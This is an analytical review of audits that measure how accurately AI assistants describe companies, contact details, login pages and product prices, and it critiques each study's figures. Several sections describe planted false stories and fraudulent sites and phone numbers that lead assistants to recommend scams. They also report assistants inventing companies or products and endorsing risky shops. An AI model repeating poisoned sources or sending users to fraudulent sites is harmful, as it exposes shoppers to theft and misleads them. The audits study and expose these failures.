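A vacuum maker might list its address, support number, website, owner, founding year and refund terms, with the date someone last checked each one. It should also list plausible but false claims, such as that it still has an office it has closed. Seer Interactive's *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* describes the agency's audit of its own brand, which covered 87 facts, including which services it doesn't offer. In 223 answers, assistants placed Seer in a San Diego office it had left. In 109, they credited it with services it doesn't offer, and in 85 they gave the wrong headcount. These three errors make up about half of all the wrong answers, so correcting a few old pages might remove many of them.

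From 1 May to 9 June 2026, Seer put 1,562 questions to six AI products and scored 28,123 answers.

| Product | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 74.2% | 1.7% | 24.1% | 97.8% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 1.3% | 27.1% | 98.2% |
| Gemini | 67.5% | 4.3% | 28.2% | 94.1% |
| Perplexity | 67.5% | 3.3% | 29.2% | 95.3% |
| Google AI Overviews | 66.3% | 5.7% | 28.0% | 92.1% |
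| Claude | 52.6% | 1.1% | 46.3% | 98.0% |
| Average | 66.0% | 2.8% | 31.2% | 95.9% |

Claude gave the fewest right answers and the fewest wrong ones. It was better for Seer than AI Overviews if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. ChatGPT gave 19 more right answers per 100 than Claude and only 0.2 more wrong ones, so Claude was better than ChatGPT only if a wrong answer does more than about 95 times as much harm as a right one does good.

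The 31% in the title overstates how often assistants declined to answer. Seer asked for some facts directly, such as where its headquarters are, and asked about the same facts more loosely in other questions. Assistants answered about 90% of each kind correctly. Seer also asked for comparisons with other agencies, and 80% of those answers were labeled "no answer". That label apparently included lists of Philadelphia agencies that left Seer out, which aren't abstentions. The published percentages imply that comparisons made up about a third of the answers. Without them, the share with no answer would fall from 31% to about 7%, and the share of wrong answers would rise from 2.8% to nearly 4%.

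Seer also scored each answer on one fact at a time. A reply that named the right headquarters counted as correct even if it made a false claim about something else, so the 2.8% is not the share of replies that contain an error.

A company that asks an assistant a question once and finds no errors has learned little, because the next answer may differ. When the marketing agency Fractl asked assistants the same buyer's question twice, roughly half of the recommended brands changed on several major platforms (reported in ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Search Engine Journal's *AI Answers About Your Locations Are Often Wrong* recommends asking each question several times in each AI product, without saved conversations or personalisation where possible, and keeping a log.

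### Choosing the record

An assistant's measured accuracy can depend more on which record the auditor treats as correct than on the assistant itself. For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the agency Seer Interactive asked seven AI products 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" They gave a number 91% of the time. Only 27% of the numbers matched the company's Google Business Profile, its listing in Google search and maps, while 64% appeared on the company's own customer service pages. When an assistant cited a source, the number appeared on the cited page 93% of the time.

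The 36% in this title is the share of phone numbers missing from the service pages. It would have been 73% if the numbers had been checked against Google profiles instead. Neither figure is the share of numbers that don't work, because a large company has many phone lines. For example, Seer found several numbers for the hotel group IHG that may all reach it. Someone would have had to call the numbers to learn how many were wrong. Seer also ranks ChatGPT lowest, at 68%. It must have measured this differently from the 64% average, since the lowest score can't be above the average.

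The 93% is more informative because it shows that the assistants mostly copied numbers and seldom invented them. Third-party sites such as GetHuman, a directory of customer service numbers, made up 59% of the sources they cited.

Insites, a marketing software vendor, checked details of local businesses against their Google profiles. Its *Does ChatGPT hallucinate local businesses?* reports that all details matched for 56% of the businesses that ChatGPT found and 48% of those that Perplexity found. The phone number was the most common mismatch, at 30% for ChatGPT and 39% for Perplexity. Many of these numbers may also be working numbers, since correct-looking numbers rarely matched Google profiles in Seer's test.

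### Missing, unsupported and false

An auditor's categories can also make a moderate problem look alarming. Searchable asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 13,365 questions about 165 London businesses and checked the answers against LinkedIn profiles and Companies House, the official British company register. *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the assistants described 93% of the businesses inaccurately, but that figure includes businesses for which a basic fact was only missing. The assistants stated at least one false fact about half of the small and medium-sized firms and 32% of the large ones.

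Empirank drew a more careful line in August 2026. It began with a pool of 3,000 local businesses and examined what an OpenAI model with web search claimed about the 182 that it recommended. PPC Land reports that the answers contained 1,257 claims that evidence could in principle settle:

| Empirank's verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 749 | 59.6% |
| Unsupported | 479 | 38.1% |
| Incorrect | 24 | 1.9% |
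| Ambiguous | 5 | 0.4% |

The 24 incorrect claims concerned 20 businesses, or one in nine of those recommended. Five of the 20 had an error that Empirank considered highly serious. Only 1.9% of claims were incorrect, but they affected this many businesses because there were about seven claims per business and few businesses had more than one error.

If all 479 unsupported claims were true, the claim error rate would be 1.9%, and if all were false, it would be 40%. James Tandy, Empirank's founder, rightly stresses that "unsupported does not mean false", but unsupported claims are probably false more often than the others, so 1.9% is best read as a minimum. Few web pages could contradict an invented credential, since trade bodies don't publish lists of businesses that aren't members. Empirank could confirm 99.5% of claims about a business's identity but only 5 of 26 claims about accreditation.

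Two of Empirank's other choices may also have lowered it. Empirank dropped nine recommendations because it couldn't reliably tell which business they referred to, and mistaking one business for another is a common source of false claims. It also left quality control to AI agents, which may share some of the audited model's mistakes. An employee of the plumbing firm could quickly have said whether it was accredited.

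### When companies grade the answers

Searchable's larger study, *The AI brand misinformation report*, relies on such employees. Searchable's software shows customers what AI products say about them, and the customers mark each fact as correct or incorrect. By 29 July 2026, 1,704 brands had graded 32,556 facts and marked 3,005 of them (9.2%) as false. They marked changeable facts false most often, at 13.5% for prices and 10.9% for funding and finances, compared with 6.9% for history and founding and 4.8% for location. Firms with up to 50 employees flagged 9.4% of facts and those with more than 250 flagged 6.3%, which fits the earlier argument that models do worse on things few people have written about. AI companies flagged 18.5%, the highest rate of any sector.

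These brands chose to use a product that finds errors about them, and a company is more likely to do that if it has already seen one, so the error rate is probably higher in this sample than among companies in general. Some customers might also grade only the facts that look wrong. Searchable reports that the rate stays near 9% however many facts a brand reviewed, which is evidence against this second bias but doesn't correct for the missing companies that never signed up.

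Employees also have an interest in the verdict, so one might mark "has high staff turnover" as false because it is unwelcome and accept an exaggerated client list. They marked only 3.4% of facts about awards and certifications as false, the lowest rate of any type. That may be because employees can confirm a certificate that no website mentions, or because they don't object when an assistant credits their company with an award it didn't win. Searchable doesn't report having anyone else regrade a sample, so the net effect of these biases is unknown. It also counts outdated facts, mistaken identity and fabrication as false without giving the share of each, so a company can't tell from the 9.2% figure how much it would gain by updating its pages.

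Among brands that reviewed at least 20 facts, 75% found at least one error. If each fact had independently had a 9.2% chance of being wrong, at least 85% of these brands would have found one. Some companies must therefore have had many errors while others had none, so the 9.2% average doesn't describe either group well.

### One answer in 16, two retailers in three

Searchable asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity more than 72,000 questions about the identity, contact details and location of British high street retailers, and compared the answers with each retailer's verified information. 365 Retail's *Nearly Two-Thirds of UK High Street Retailers Suffer from AI Chatbot Inaccuracies* reports that only one answer in 16 was false, but that the assistants got at least one fact wrong about 64% of retailers.

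Both figures can be true because Searchable asked many questions about each shop and counted a shop as affected if even one answer was false. The press coverage doesn't give the number of shops. If Searchable asked 81 questions about each, the average in the London test, about five answers per shop would have been false. Independent errors would then have affected more than 99% of shops, not 64%. The errors must therefore have been concentrated, with around eight per affected shop. A wrong address in one directory could cause this by misleading several chatbots, or the same chatbot several times.

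The share of affected retailers also rises with the number of questions per shop. In Leeds, where Searchable asked more than 4,300 of the questions, the share was 57%, according to Business Up North's *More than half of Leeds’ high street retailers*. This can be compared with the national figure only if Searchable asked as many questions per shop in Leeds as it did nationally. The share of false answers is a better basis for comparison. It was 10% for Perplexity, 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT.

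Wrong postcodes were the most common error, at one in ten, even though the questions named the town. The median distance between the right and wrong locations was just over a kilometre, but in 15% of cases the two were at least 20 miles apart. A shopper could walk a kilometre to the right address, but a shop would probably lose customers who were sent to another city.

### Wrong numbers, wrong websites and fraud

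In the same test, about one in 15 of the website answers gave a dead link, a lookalike site or another business's site. A lookalike site may belong to a criminal trying to steal the customer's password or card number.

Netcraft, which sells services that detect and remove phishing sites, asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using ordinary words such as "I lost my bookmark". Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the answers contained 131 different site addresses on 97 domains (a domain is the part of an address that someone registers). Of these domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, so the brands didn't control 34% of them. Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) repeats the 34%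 as a share of the 131 addresses rather than the 97 domains.

Netcraft counted each domain once, however often it came up, but presents the result as a one-in-three chance that a user gets a wrong site. If a model gives a bank's correct address nine times and an invented one once, half of the domains are wrong but only 10% of the answers are. Because wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones, the share of users who would have been misled was probably well below a third.

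Data on the links people clicked suggest a much smaller problem. Stan Ventures reports an analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs, in which about 1.0% of the pages that visitors reached from ChatGPT were probably missing, compared with 0.15% from Google. But the data come from websites that use Ahrefs' analytics tool, so they exclude clicks on unregistered domains, which have no website to record the visit. Netcraft was most worried about links to such domains.

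*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, is newer and far larger. It comes from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filtering. Unit 42 gave two small models from 2025 a total of 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and got 2.1 million different web addresses, of which 37% didn't exist and 0.6% were known to be malicious. The prompts exploited models' known weaknesses, such as accepting false premises, so these rates don't apply to a shopper's plain question. About half of the non-existent addresses were invented pages on real domains. These waste a customer's time, but a stranger can't take them over. In about 11% of the non-existent addresses, the model had invented the main domain itself.

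Unit 42's monitoring results are more worrying than its percentages. It kept a list of unregistered domains that the models had invented and watched for anyone registering them. On 8 March 2026 the models produced addresses on a made-up domain for a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March someone registered that domain and put up a fake shop that collected card details. The case shows that models and criminals can arrive at the same plausible names, so a harmless invented address may become dangerous within weeks. It doesn't show that the attacker got the name from a model, or that an assistant sent anyone to the shop.

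Assistants with web search can also link to fraudulent sites that already exist. When Netcraft's researchers asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, its top link was a free Google Sites page imitating the bank. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test of 151 brands by Podqi, a brand-protection company. Podqi asked assistants where to buy each brand and what its regional websites were. Risky sites, which included imitations of real shops and sellers of knockoffs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The assistants recommended the risky site in 57% of these answers, listed it without comment in 34% and warned against it in 9%.

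Wrong answers from assistants are a particular risk for a company that has closed its website. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and became part of Next. Futurism reports that ChatGPT then recommended fraudulent copies of its site to people looking for its bags. ChatGPT should have said that the official site no longer existed, but a search for the brand is unlikely to turn up that information. Next could have made it easier to find by keeping a page at the old address.

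Fraudsters plant phone numbers as well. In September, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI were directing people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes travellers who lost thousands of dollars. Neither article gives the frequency of fake numbers, and a test of a few hundred answers might not include one. To find them, a company does better to search regularly for its own name with "phone number" in every assistant its customers use, and to call any number it doesn't recognise.

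### False stories planted online

A single page can shape how assistants describe a company, even when nobody intends it to. Assistants kept mentioning high staff turnover at the agency Seer Interactive, which traced the claim to one client review from 2018. Seer reports that the review was a source in 38% of 1,152 answers about the agency. Seer's staff retention over the previous year was 79%, about average for its industry. An auditor would struggle to label the "high turnover" claim accurate or inaccurate, because a client did write it and "high" has no exact meaning.

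In late 2025 Mateusz Makosiewicz of Ahrefs, which sells a tool for monitoring brands in AI answers, tested how AI products respond to planted stories. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes how he invented Xarumei, a maker of luxury paperweights, and built it a website. He then asked eight AI products 56 questions, most of them based on a false premise, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 answered 53 or 54 correctly. Perplexity failed about 40%, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Claude never used the website and kept answering that the brand didn't exist.

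Makosiewicz next published an official FAQ that denied the rumours and three false accounts that contradicted the FAQ and one another: a blog post, a Reddit discussion with a supposed insider, and an article on the publishing site Medium. The Medium article debunked some of the other false claims but added new ones, including a founder called Jennifer Lawson and a workshop in Portland. When he repeated the questions, Perplexity and Gemini, which had earlier doubted that the company existed, gave false information from the planted sources in 37% to 39% of their answers. The two ChatGPT models did so in under 7% of theirs and cited the official page in 84%.

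Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* objects that Xarumei had no history, customers or press coverage, so nothing marked its website as more official than the Medium article. The official page also mostly declined to give details, while the planted sources supplied names and numbers. Of the 56 questions, 49 presupposed an answer. By this argument, the experiment shows that assistants prefer text that answers the question, but little about how they treat a real brand.

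This is largely right about established companies. Levi's has decades of coverage that an anonymous post would have to outweigh. But a new company resembles Xarumei, and its customers can't tell an invented founder from a real one either. The article is less convincing when it suggests that Perplexity sensibly took Xarumei for a misspelling of Xiaomi, because a sensible system would have asked which company the user meant. Another weakness of the experiment is that Makosiewicz published his denials and the false stories at the same time, so he can't tell how much the denials helped, although his main advice is to publish them.

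Fractl went further and tested nine models on a company it had invented, which had no website. Six of them recommended the company in 94% to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs. Two others did so less often or with caveats, and only Claude Fable 5 consistently left it out as unverifiable. These recommendations may harm an honest competitor more than a wrong postcode would, because they send its customers to a business that doesn't exist.

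### Whether newer models do better

None of the audits by Searchable, Seer, Empirank, Netcraft or Podqi repeats its questions across successive generations of a model, so they can't show whether assistants have become more reliable about companies. Claude Fable 5 was the newest model in Fractl's test, but the test included no older Claude, so the result may reflect the developer as much as the model's generation. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 did equally well on Ahrefs' questions, but ChatGPT-4's score was already close to the maximum.

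The closest test comes from an academic paper, *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026), which asked two versions each of Gemini Flash and Claude Sonnet about the domains of 36 brands that phishers often imitate. The models had to list 50 domains that a brand owns, name the brand associated with a given domain, and judge whether a domain belongs to a brand. For the last task, the table shows results for models with access to WHOIS, a lookup service that shows who registered a domain. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model recognises most of a brand's domains and rarely accepts domains the brand doesn't own.

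| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed domains that were the brand's, from memory | 74% | 77% | 82% | 54% |
| Domains matched to the right brand, from memory | 75% | 89% | 62% | 89% |
| Ownership judged with WHOIS (F1) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Both newer models were much better at matching a domain to a brand. On the other two tasks, Gemini barely changed and Claude got worse. Sonnet 4.6 listed domains perfectly for some well-known brands but made them up for smaller ones. The instructions probably contributed to this, because they required exactly 50 domains, with no option to list fewer.

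The lookup mattered more than the generation. Sonnet 4.5 recognised only 11% of the brands' own domains from memory, but 79% with WHOIS. It almost never accepted a domain that wasn't the brand's, and rejecting a real domain is a safer error than accepting a phishing site. Web search was less dependable. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used it to list domains, the search tool timed out for most brands and the model invented plausible domains instead. Only 5% of the domains it listed were right, compared with 74% from memory. An audit done only while search is working would miss this failure.

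## Checking what assistants say about products and prices

A company can check claims about itself against its own records, but product facts are more scattered. The maker publishes the specifications, each shop sets its own price, and a product may sell out between the assistant's answer and the check. A tester therefore has to collect these facts into a reference record before scoring the assistant's answers.

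### Building the record

The best source for checking a specification is usually the manufacturer's manual or data sheet for the exact model number. Retailers' pages are easier to find, but retailers copy one another's mistakes, and some pages now contain values that a language model filled in. The tester also needs to know the conditions under which a number holds. If a cordless vacuum cleaner runs for 60 minutes at its lowest setting and 12 at its highest, an assistant that says only "60 minutes" is accurate, but most buyers will be disappointed by the run time they get.

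A price belongs to one offer at one time. The table uses invented prices for the vacuum from the earlier sections.

| Detail to record | Why the price needs it |
|---|---|
| Variant | The standard edition costs $249 and the pet edition $329 |
| Seller | The maker charges $249, and a marketplace seller asks $180 for a used one |
| Region and currency | The "$339" on the Canadian site is in Canadian dollars |
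| Terms | The $239 price is for members, and delivery adds $15 |
| Time | The $199 sale ended on Sunday night |

An assistant may assume the wrong country if the question doesn't name one. When the British consumer organisation Which? asked five AI tools 15 personal finance questions, the answers centred on the United States unless the question mentioned the UK. A tester should therefore record where the question was asked as well as where the shop is.

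When a tester collects answers first and checks them later, prices may change in between. If 3% of prices change each day, about 19% of the answers that were right would look wrong after a week. It is safer to save a dated copy of the shop's page within minutes of each answer.

Availability depends on all these details and on the delivery address. A page may show "in stock" for a vacuum that the shop can't deliver to the shopper's postcode until next week. The most reliable check is to choose the exact variant, put it in a cart and enter the postcode. OpenAI warns in its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* that merchants' changes to prices and shipping terms can take time to reach ChatGPT. It tells shoppers to confirm the final price, availability, size, colour and return policy with the merchant. According to Fortune (2025), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has complained that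 shopping agents often show incorrect prices and delivery estimates, though Amazon competes with them.

A tester also needs the seller's name, because an assistant could quote the vacuum's $89 price correctly and still send the shopper to a fraudulent shop. Landymore reports that in Podqi's test, the assistants were most likely to show risky shops when asked about smaller brands or a brand's regional websites.

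### The 86% headline

In September 2026 Product.ai, which also ran one of the earlier surveys of shoppers, published a test of the product facts that assistants give. It put 220 questions about laptops, TVs, mattresses, sunscreen, robot vacuums and other goods to the free and paid tiers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked each question five times on each tier and collected 8,794 of the expected 8,800 responses. The News International reports that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict, meaning a contradiction in some easily checked detail.

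The 86% in *Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time* (Cawley, 2026), an article on the technology site Tech.co, is the share of questions on which some of about 40 answers contradicted others. The article presents this share as an error rate, but a question can count as a conflict even when most of the answers are right. This would happen if one tier kept giving the wrong weight for a laptop and the other seven gave the right one.

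A fairly low error rate could produce this result. If each answer contained five checkable facts, and each tier got 4.8% of them wrong independently of the others, at least one of the eight tiers would have a fact wrong on 86% of questions. The conflict rate isn't enough to calculate the true error rate, though, because two assistants can conflict without either being wrong, for example when they correctly quote different shops' prices. And if all eight tiers repeat the same outdated specification, there is no conflict.

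Conflicts appeared on 75% of plain factual questions and 97% of questions comparing two products. If a question about one product has a 75% chance of producing a conflict, two unrelated questions of that kind have a 94% chance of producing at least one. Most of the difference may therefore come from comparisons containing more facts, so it doesn't show that assistants are worse at comparing.

Of the 913 price answers that Product.ai could verify, 85% matched the current listing and about 137 were wrong. Business Journal Daily reported from a Product.ai survey that 86% of AI users check recommendations elsewhere, but that figure is not an error rate for the assistants.

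A 15% error rate for prices is still poor. It is over six times the invented 2.4% limit for product questions and 60 times the 0.25% limit for prices stated in the seller's name. The 913 answers were only about a tenth of all responses, and answers that a tester can verify probably concern products with clear listings, so prices that are harder to verify may well be wrong more often.

When a price was wrong, it was off by a median of $300. Cawley quotes the researchers as finding "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". The test included many expensive goods, so the $300 figure doesn't apply to cheap items. If the assistants had estimated prices from memory, one would expect many near misses. They may instead have given the price of the wrong variant, since a mattress or a TV can cost several hundred dollars more in the next size up, and a laptop in the next configuration.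 Prices from large sales that had ended could also explain the pattern. A shop that wants to fix such errors should check that its assistant matches the right SKU before it pays for more frequent price updates.

If an assistant quotes a price that is too low, the shopper will find out at checkout, but if it quotes one that is $300 too high, the shopper may drop the product without visiting the shop. Neither article reports what share of the wrong prices were too high, which is the figure a merchant would most want.

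The News International also reports how often each service made what Product.ai calls costly errors. Gemini had the highest rates, 56% on its free tier and 54% on its paid one. Claude's rate was 44% on its free tier and 21% on its paid one. The paid tiers of ChatGPT and Perplexity had rates of 17% and 14%. Only 15% of the price answers were wrong overall, so these rates must cover more than prices. Without a definition of "costly", they are useful only for comparing services. Gemini's free tier was also the least consistent, giving conflicting answers to a repeated question 29% of the time.

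Paying therefore made a large difference with Claude and hardly any with Gemini, so a merchant should test the tier that its customers use. The ranking of services also depends on the kind of fact, so the assistant with the most accurate specifications may not send people to the right shop. Perplexity did best here but gave the most false answers in Searchable's test of British retailers' details, where Gemini did much better.

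Dakota Nunley, head of search product at Product.ai, a company that checks product claims, advises shoppers to compare several assistants or visit the manufacturer's website. The website is the better choice because different assistants can make the same mistake.

### Missing facts and regulated goods

A test that scores only the facts an assistant states can't reveal a missing warning. Smarter Sorting's *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* (2026) describes a test that did count omissions. The company classifies products and their ingredients for safety and compliance, and sells this service to businesses. It chose 100 SKUs in ten categories, half of them in categories where regulation matters and half in less regulated ones as controls. It then took each SKU through five steps with ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot:

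1. The tester said they were considering the product and asked whether it was a good choice.
2. The assistant had to give the exact brand, name and variant of the product it recommended.
3. It had to list the ingredients and point out any that were irritating, allergenic or regulated.
4. It had to say whether the product could arrive in the United States by a given date, with the retailer, stock status, price and shipping estimate.
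5. It had to complete the purchase or show the final cost and the path to the checkout.

Smarter Sorting compared the answers with its own regulatory data and with retailers' and manufacturers' pages that it had checked by hand. It counted any difference in a product's identity, ingredients, hazards or regulatory status as an error, but allowed prices and shipping estimates to vary within a reasonable range.

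On this standard, 71.8% of the steps fell short of complete reliability. Like Product.ai's 86%, this is not an error rate, because an answer could fall short by leaving out one ingredient, and an assistant with no checkout couldn't complete the last step however much it knew. Claude, for example, came second of the five for correct product attributes but had no way to buy anything. The platforms' success rates ranged from 13.6% to 43.4%. ChatGPT and Copilot, which had access to structured data from merchants, did substantially better than assistants that relied mainly on crawling the web. This fits the case for product feeds, but the platforms also used different models, so the test can't isolate the effect of the data.

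The availability step failed in 52.7% of cases. For a shop, this may matter more than the overall figure, because it suggests that assistants can describe a product well and still be wrong about whether anyone can deliver it. But the step covered five things, and a wrong delivery estimate is much less serious than a claim that a sold-out product is in stock. A shop that repeats the test should score delivery estimates and stock claims separately.

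Smarter Sorting recorded 234 cases of variant confusion, more than any other kind of failure. In these cases, an assistant identified the right product family but picked the wrong size, shade, formulation or edition. The steps were linked, so one mistake could carry over into later answers. If each step could have at most one such case, the 234 came from between 47 and 234 of the 500 conversations. Some may not have been mistakes, because the second step asked which product the assistant thought the shopper should buy, and suggesting a better size could have been sensible advice.

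The test's most useful results are those for regulated goods. Assistants left out many more necessary facts about these products than for other goods, though they weren't necessarily worse at identifying them or stating correct facts about them. In 190 cases, the answer omitted a hazard and was vague about regulation. The definition used here doesn't count omissions as hallucinations, so an answer that correctly lists four of a cleaning product's five ingredients has a claim error rate of zero. That answer is dangerous if the shopper is allergic to the fifth. For goods like these, a shop needs to list the facts that every answer must contain and count any missing fact as a failure.

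The checker can also mark correct ingredients as errors. "Isopropyl alcohol" and "2-propanol" are names for the same substance, but software that compares spellings would treat them as different. Language models learn from text that uses both names, and current ones handle common synonyms easily, so Smarter Sorting, which sells a database of such synonyms, is probably wrong to suggest that they match names by spelling too. A tester should still put the synonyms in the record, because the scoring software may not recognize them.

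The test used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, among other models, and newer ones have since replaced them. Smarter Sorting has published its protocol and scoring rules, so anyone can rerun the test on current assistants or adapt it to their own catalogue.

### Prices that nobody published

Some products have no public price to record. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports on an audit of 1,101 pricing pages by BeSeenByAI, which sells services that help companies get AI systems to cite their websites. The audit found that 32.8% of the pages showed no price to an automated reader. In about four in ten of these cases, the seller had left the price out on purpose, because it wanted to discuss pricing on a sales call or charged by usage or number of users. The rest were accidental. Most of those pages contained no usable price,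 while a smaller share loaded the price with JavaScript, which a basic page fetch doesn't run.

BeSeenByAI then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search on, how much 136 brands cost when the brands' websites showed no price anywhere. The assistants stated a price in 78.5% of their responses, compared with 96.7% for 50 control pages that did show a price.

Many of those prices may have been correct. A software firm that doesn't publish its prices may still have a reseller that lists them or a customer who posted an invoice. The 78.5% is the share of responses that gave a price that couldn't be confirmed on the official website. Those prices are unsupported until someone checks them with the vendor.

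The citations didn't make this clear to shoppers. About 66% of the answers for the 136 sites cited the brand's own domain, and 78.5% stated a price, so at least 44% did both, even though the cited domain showed no price. A shopper would take the official link as the source of the number. Review and comparison sites, such as G2 and Capterra, made up roughly a quarter of the outside citations.

Different assistants gave different numbers for 38 of the about 97 sites (39.2%) where BeSeenByAI could compare them. The researchers checked all 38 by hand.

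| What the check found | Sites |
|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| A wrong number for the right company | 10 |
| A different business with the same name | 6 |
| Effectively the same figure | 4 |
| An error by the researchers | 1 |

The assistants invented at most the ten wrong numbers, and some of those may have been old prices. In the largest group, all the answers could have been true, like the two prices of the software subscription in the first section. An automated test that flagged any difference would have reported 38 problems, of which only 16 clearly involved a false price. The researchers examined only the sites on which assistants disagreed, so they would have missed any wrong number the assistants agreed on for the other 59.

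Each cause needs a different fix. A company can reduce confusion between plans by putting the billing period next to each price. If it shares a name with another business, it needs a page that clearly identifies it. If an old price is still on a review site, the company has to ask the site to update it. For a company that sells only by quote, the best step is probably to state on its website that it doesn't publish prices, so that assistants can repeat that.

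Where the price was clearly visible, the assistants disagreed roughly one-sixth as often. Ben Pines, a co-founder of BeSeenByAI, concludes that brands should make sure AI crawlers can read their pricing pages. His company sells help with this, but the advice is sensible. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, though, because companies that show their prices tend to have simpler ones, which assistants would disagree about less anyway. The test was also run only once, so it can't separate differences between assistants from the ordinary variation between one answer and the next.

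### Accurate prices that cost shoppers more

An assistant can quote a shop's current price correctly even when the shopper could find the product for less elsewhere. Productrise, which sells software for tracking products in Google's results, compared prices in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, with those in the free product listings of ordinary search. It collected over 100,000 results pages and AI Mode responses in the United States and Britain from 9 to 31 August 2026. PPC Land reports that when the same product appeared in both for the same search on the same day, the first price in AI Mode was 21.6% higher on average.

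That average comes largely from a few extreme cases. The two prices were identical for 61.9% of the matched products, while AI Mode's price was higher for about 26% and lower for about 12%. Where it was higher, the median difference was 22.2% but the average was 88.5%, partly because some pairs matched a used item in ordinary search with a new one in AI Mode. Where it was lower, the median difference was 7.8%. If every difference had been equal to the median for its group, AI Mode's prices would have been only about 5% higher overall.

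(Productrise also states that prices agreed about 68% of the time, which PPC Land points out is inconsistent with the other figures. The averages multiply out to 21.6% only if 61.9% agreed, so the 68% is probably the mistake.)

Even 5% would matter to a shopper, but a normal accuracy test wouldn't detect it, because a checker who opened the shop that AI Mode named would find the quoted price and mark the answer correct. The lead seller differed for 49.6% of the matched products, so AI Mode was often showing a different shop's offer. Both offers were real, and the cheaper one was often a click away in a side panel. Brodie Clark, a search consultant whom PPC Land quotes, has found that shoppers tend to end up clicking on the cheapest retailer anyway.

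According to OpenAI's help page, the first price ChatGPT shows usually comes from the first merchant listed and may not be the lowest available. If another shop charges $249, an assistant that answers "it costs $269" gives one shop's correct price but overstates what the shopper has to pay. A better answer would be "$269 at this shop, and from $249 elsewhere".

To test for this, a checker has to record both the quoted price and the lowest price from an acceptable seller. Deciding which sellers are acceptable takes judgement, because the cheapest offer may be fraudulent, or the product may be used or slow to arrive. In those cases, an assistant helps the shopper by skipping the offer. Productrise's results can't be used to work out how often there was a good reason for AI Mode's choice.

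The products that assistants show may also cost more. The median product price was $149 in AI Mode and $100 in ordinary search, but AI Mode showed only 3.9 products per response, compared with 27.8 in ordinary search, and few products appeared in both, so the two medians describe different goods. Independent support comes from an experiment by Amit Zac and Michal Gal, who report in ProMarket that people who shopped with chatbots ended up with established brands at higher prices, without a clear improvement in quality. The honest small maker from the earlier section on costs could therefore lose a sale even when the assistant gets every fact right.

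### Whether the product meets the request

OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a feature that spends several minutes reading websites and then writes a buyer's guide. The feature runs on a version of GPT-5 mini that OpenAI trained for shopping. OpenAI wrote difficult requests with many constraints to test it and published its "product accuracy", the percentage of products in each response that met the user's requirements, such as price, colour, material and specifications.

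Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports results of 64% for shopping research, 56% for GPT-5 Thinking and 37% for ChatGPT Search. Search Engine Journal also reports 37% for ChatGPT Search, but 52% for shopping research. Shopping research therefore did better than ChatGPT Search by 27 or 15 percentage points, depending on the source.

At 64% accuracy, nearly two in five recommended products would break at least one of the shopper's conditions. This failure rate isn't comparable to Product.ai's 15% of wrong prices, because a product has to meet every condition to count as accurate. If a request has five conditions and an assistant meets each one 91.5% of the time, independently, 64% of its products will meet all five. A product can also fail a condition without the assistant saying anything false. For example, an assistant asked for a laptop under $1,000 may recommend one and correctly state that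 it costs $1,050.

The score can also be too high. A vacuum that meets all the shopper's conditions counts as accurate even if the assistant gives the wrong noise level, as long as the shopper didn't ask about noise. A seller would have to check separately whether the assistant's statements are true. OpenAI recommends a regular ChatGPT response for checking a price or confirming a feature, so its test doesn't cover the simple questions on which Product.ai found fewer conflicts. OpenAI also warns that shopping research can get prices and availability wrong. The figures are a year old, and newer models probably do better.

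### What consumer organisations found

Consumer organisations don't sell AI monitoring, but they sell product reviews, which compete with assistants' free advice. Their tests of assistants are small, and none gives an error rate for product facts. However, they have tried the products themselves, so they have records that most other testers lack.

For Consumer Reports' *Can You Use AI to Help You Buy a Car?*, Keith Barry asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for the most reliable three-row SUV, and then for comparisons. The recommendations almost always included the Toyota Grand Highlander Hybrid, which Barry considers very reliable. But ChatGPT also recommended a "2026 Cadillac XT6", a model Cadillac discontinued in the United States in 2025, and a "Lexus TX350h", which doesn't exist. All three assistants mixed up model years in their comparison charts, even for a recently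 redesigned vehicle.

These errors closely resemble those in the vendors' tests. A model year is a kind of product variant, and the invented Lexus, like the invented software packages, has a name that fits the pattern of real ones. This gives some reason to believe the vendors about the kinds of mistakes assistants make, even if their percentages need to be read with care.

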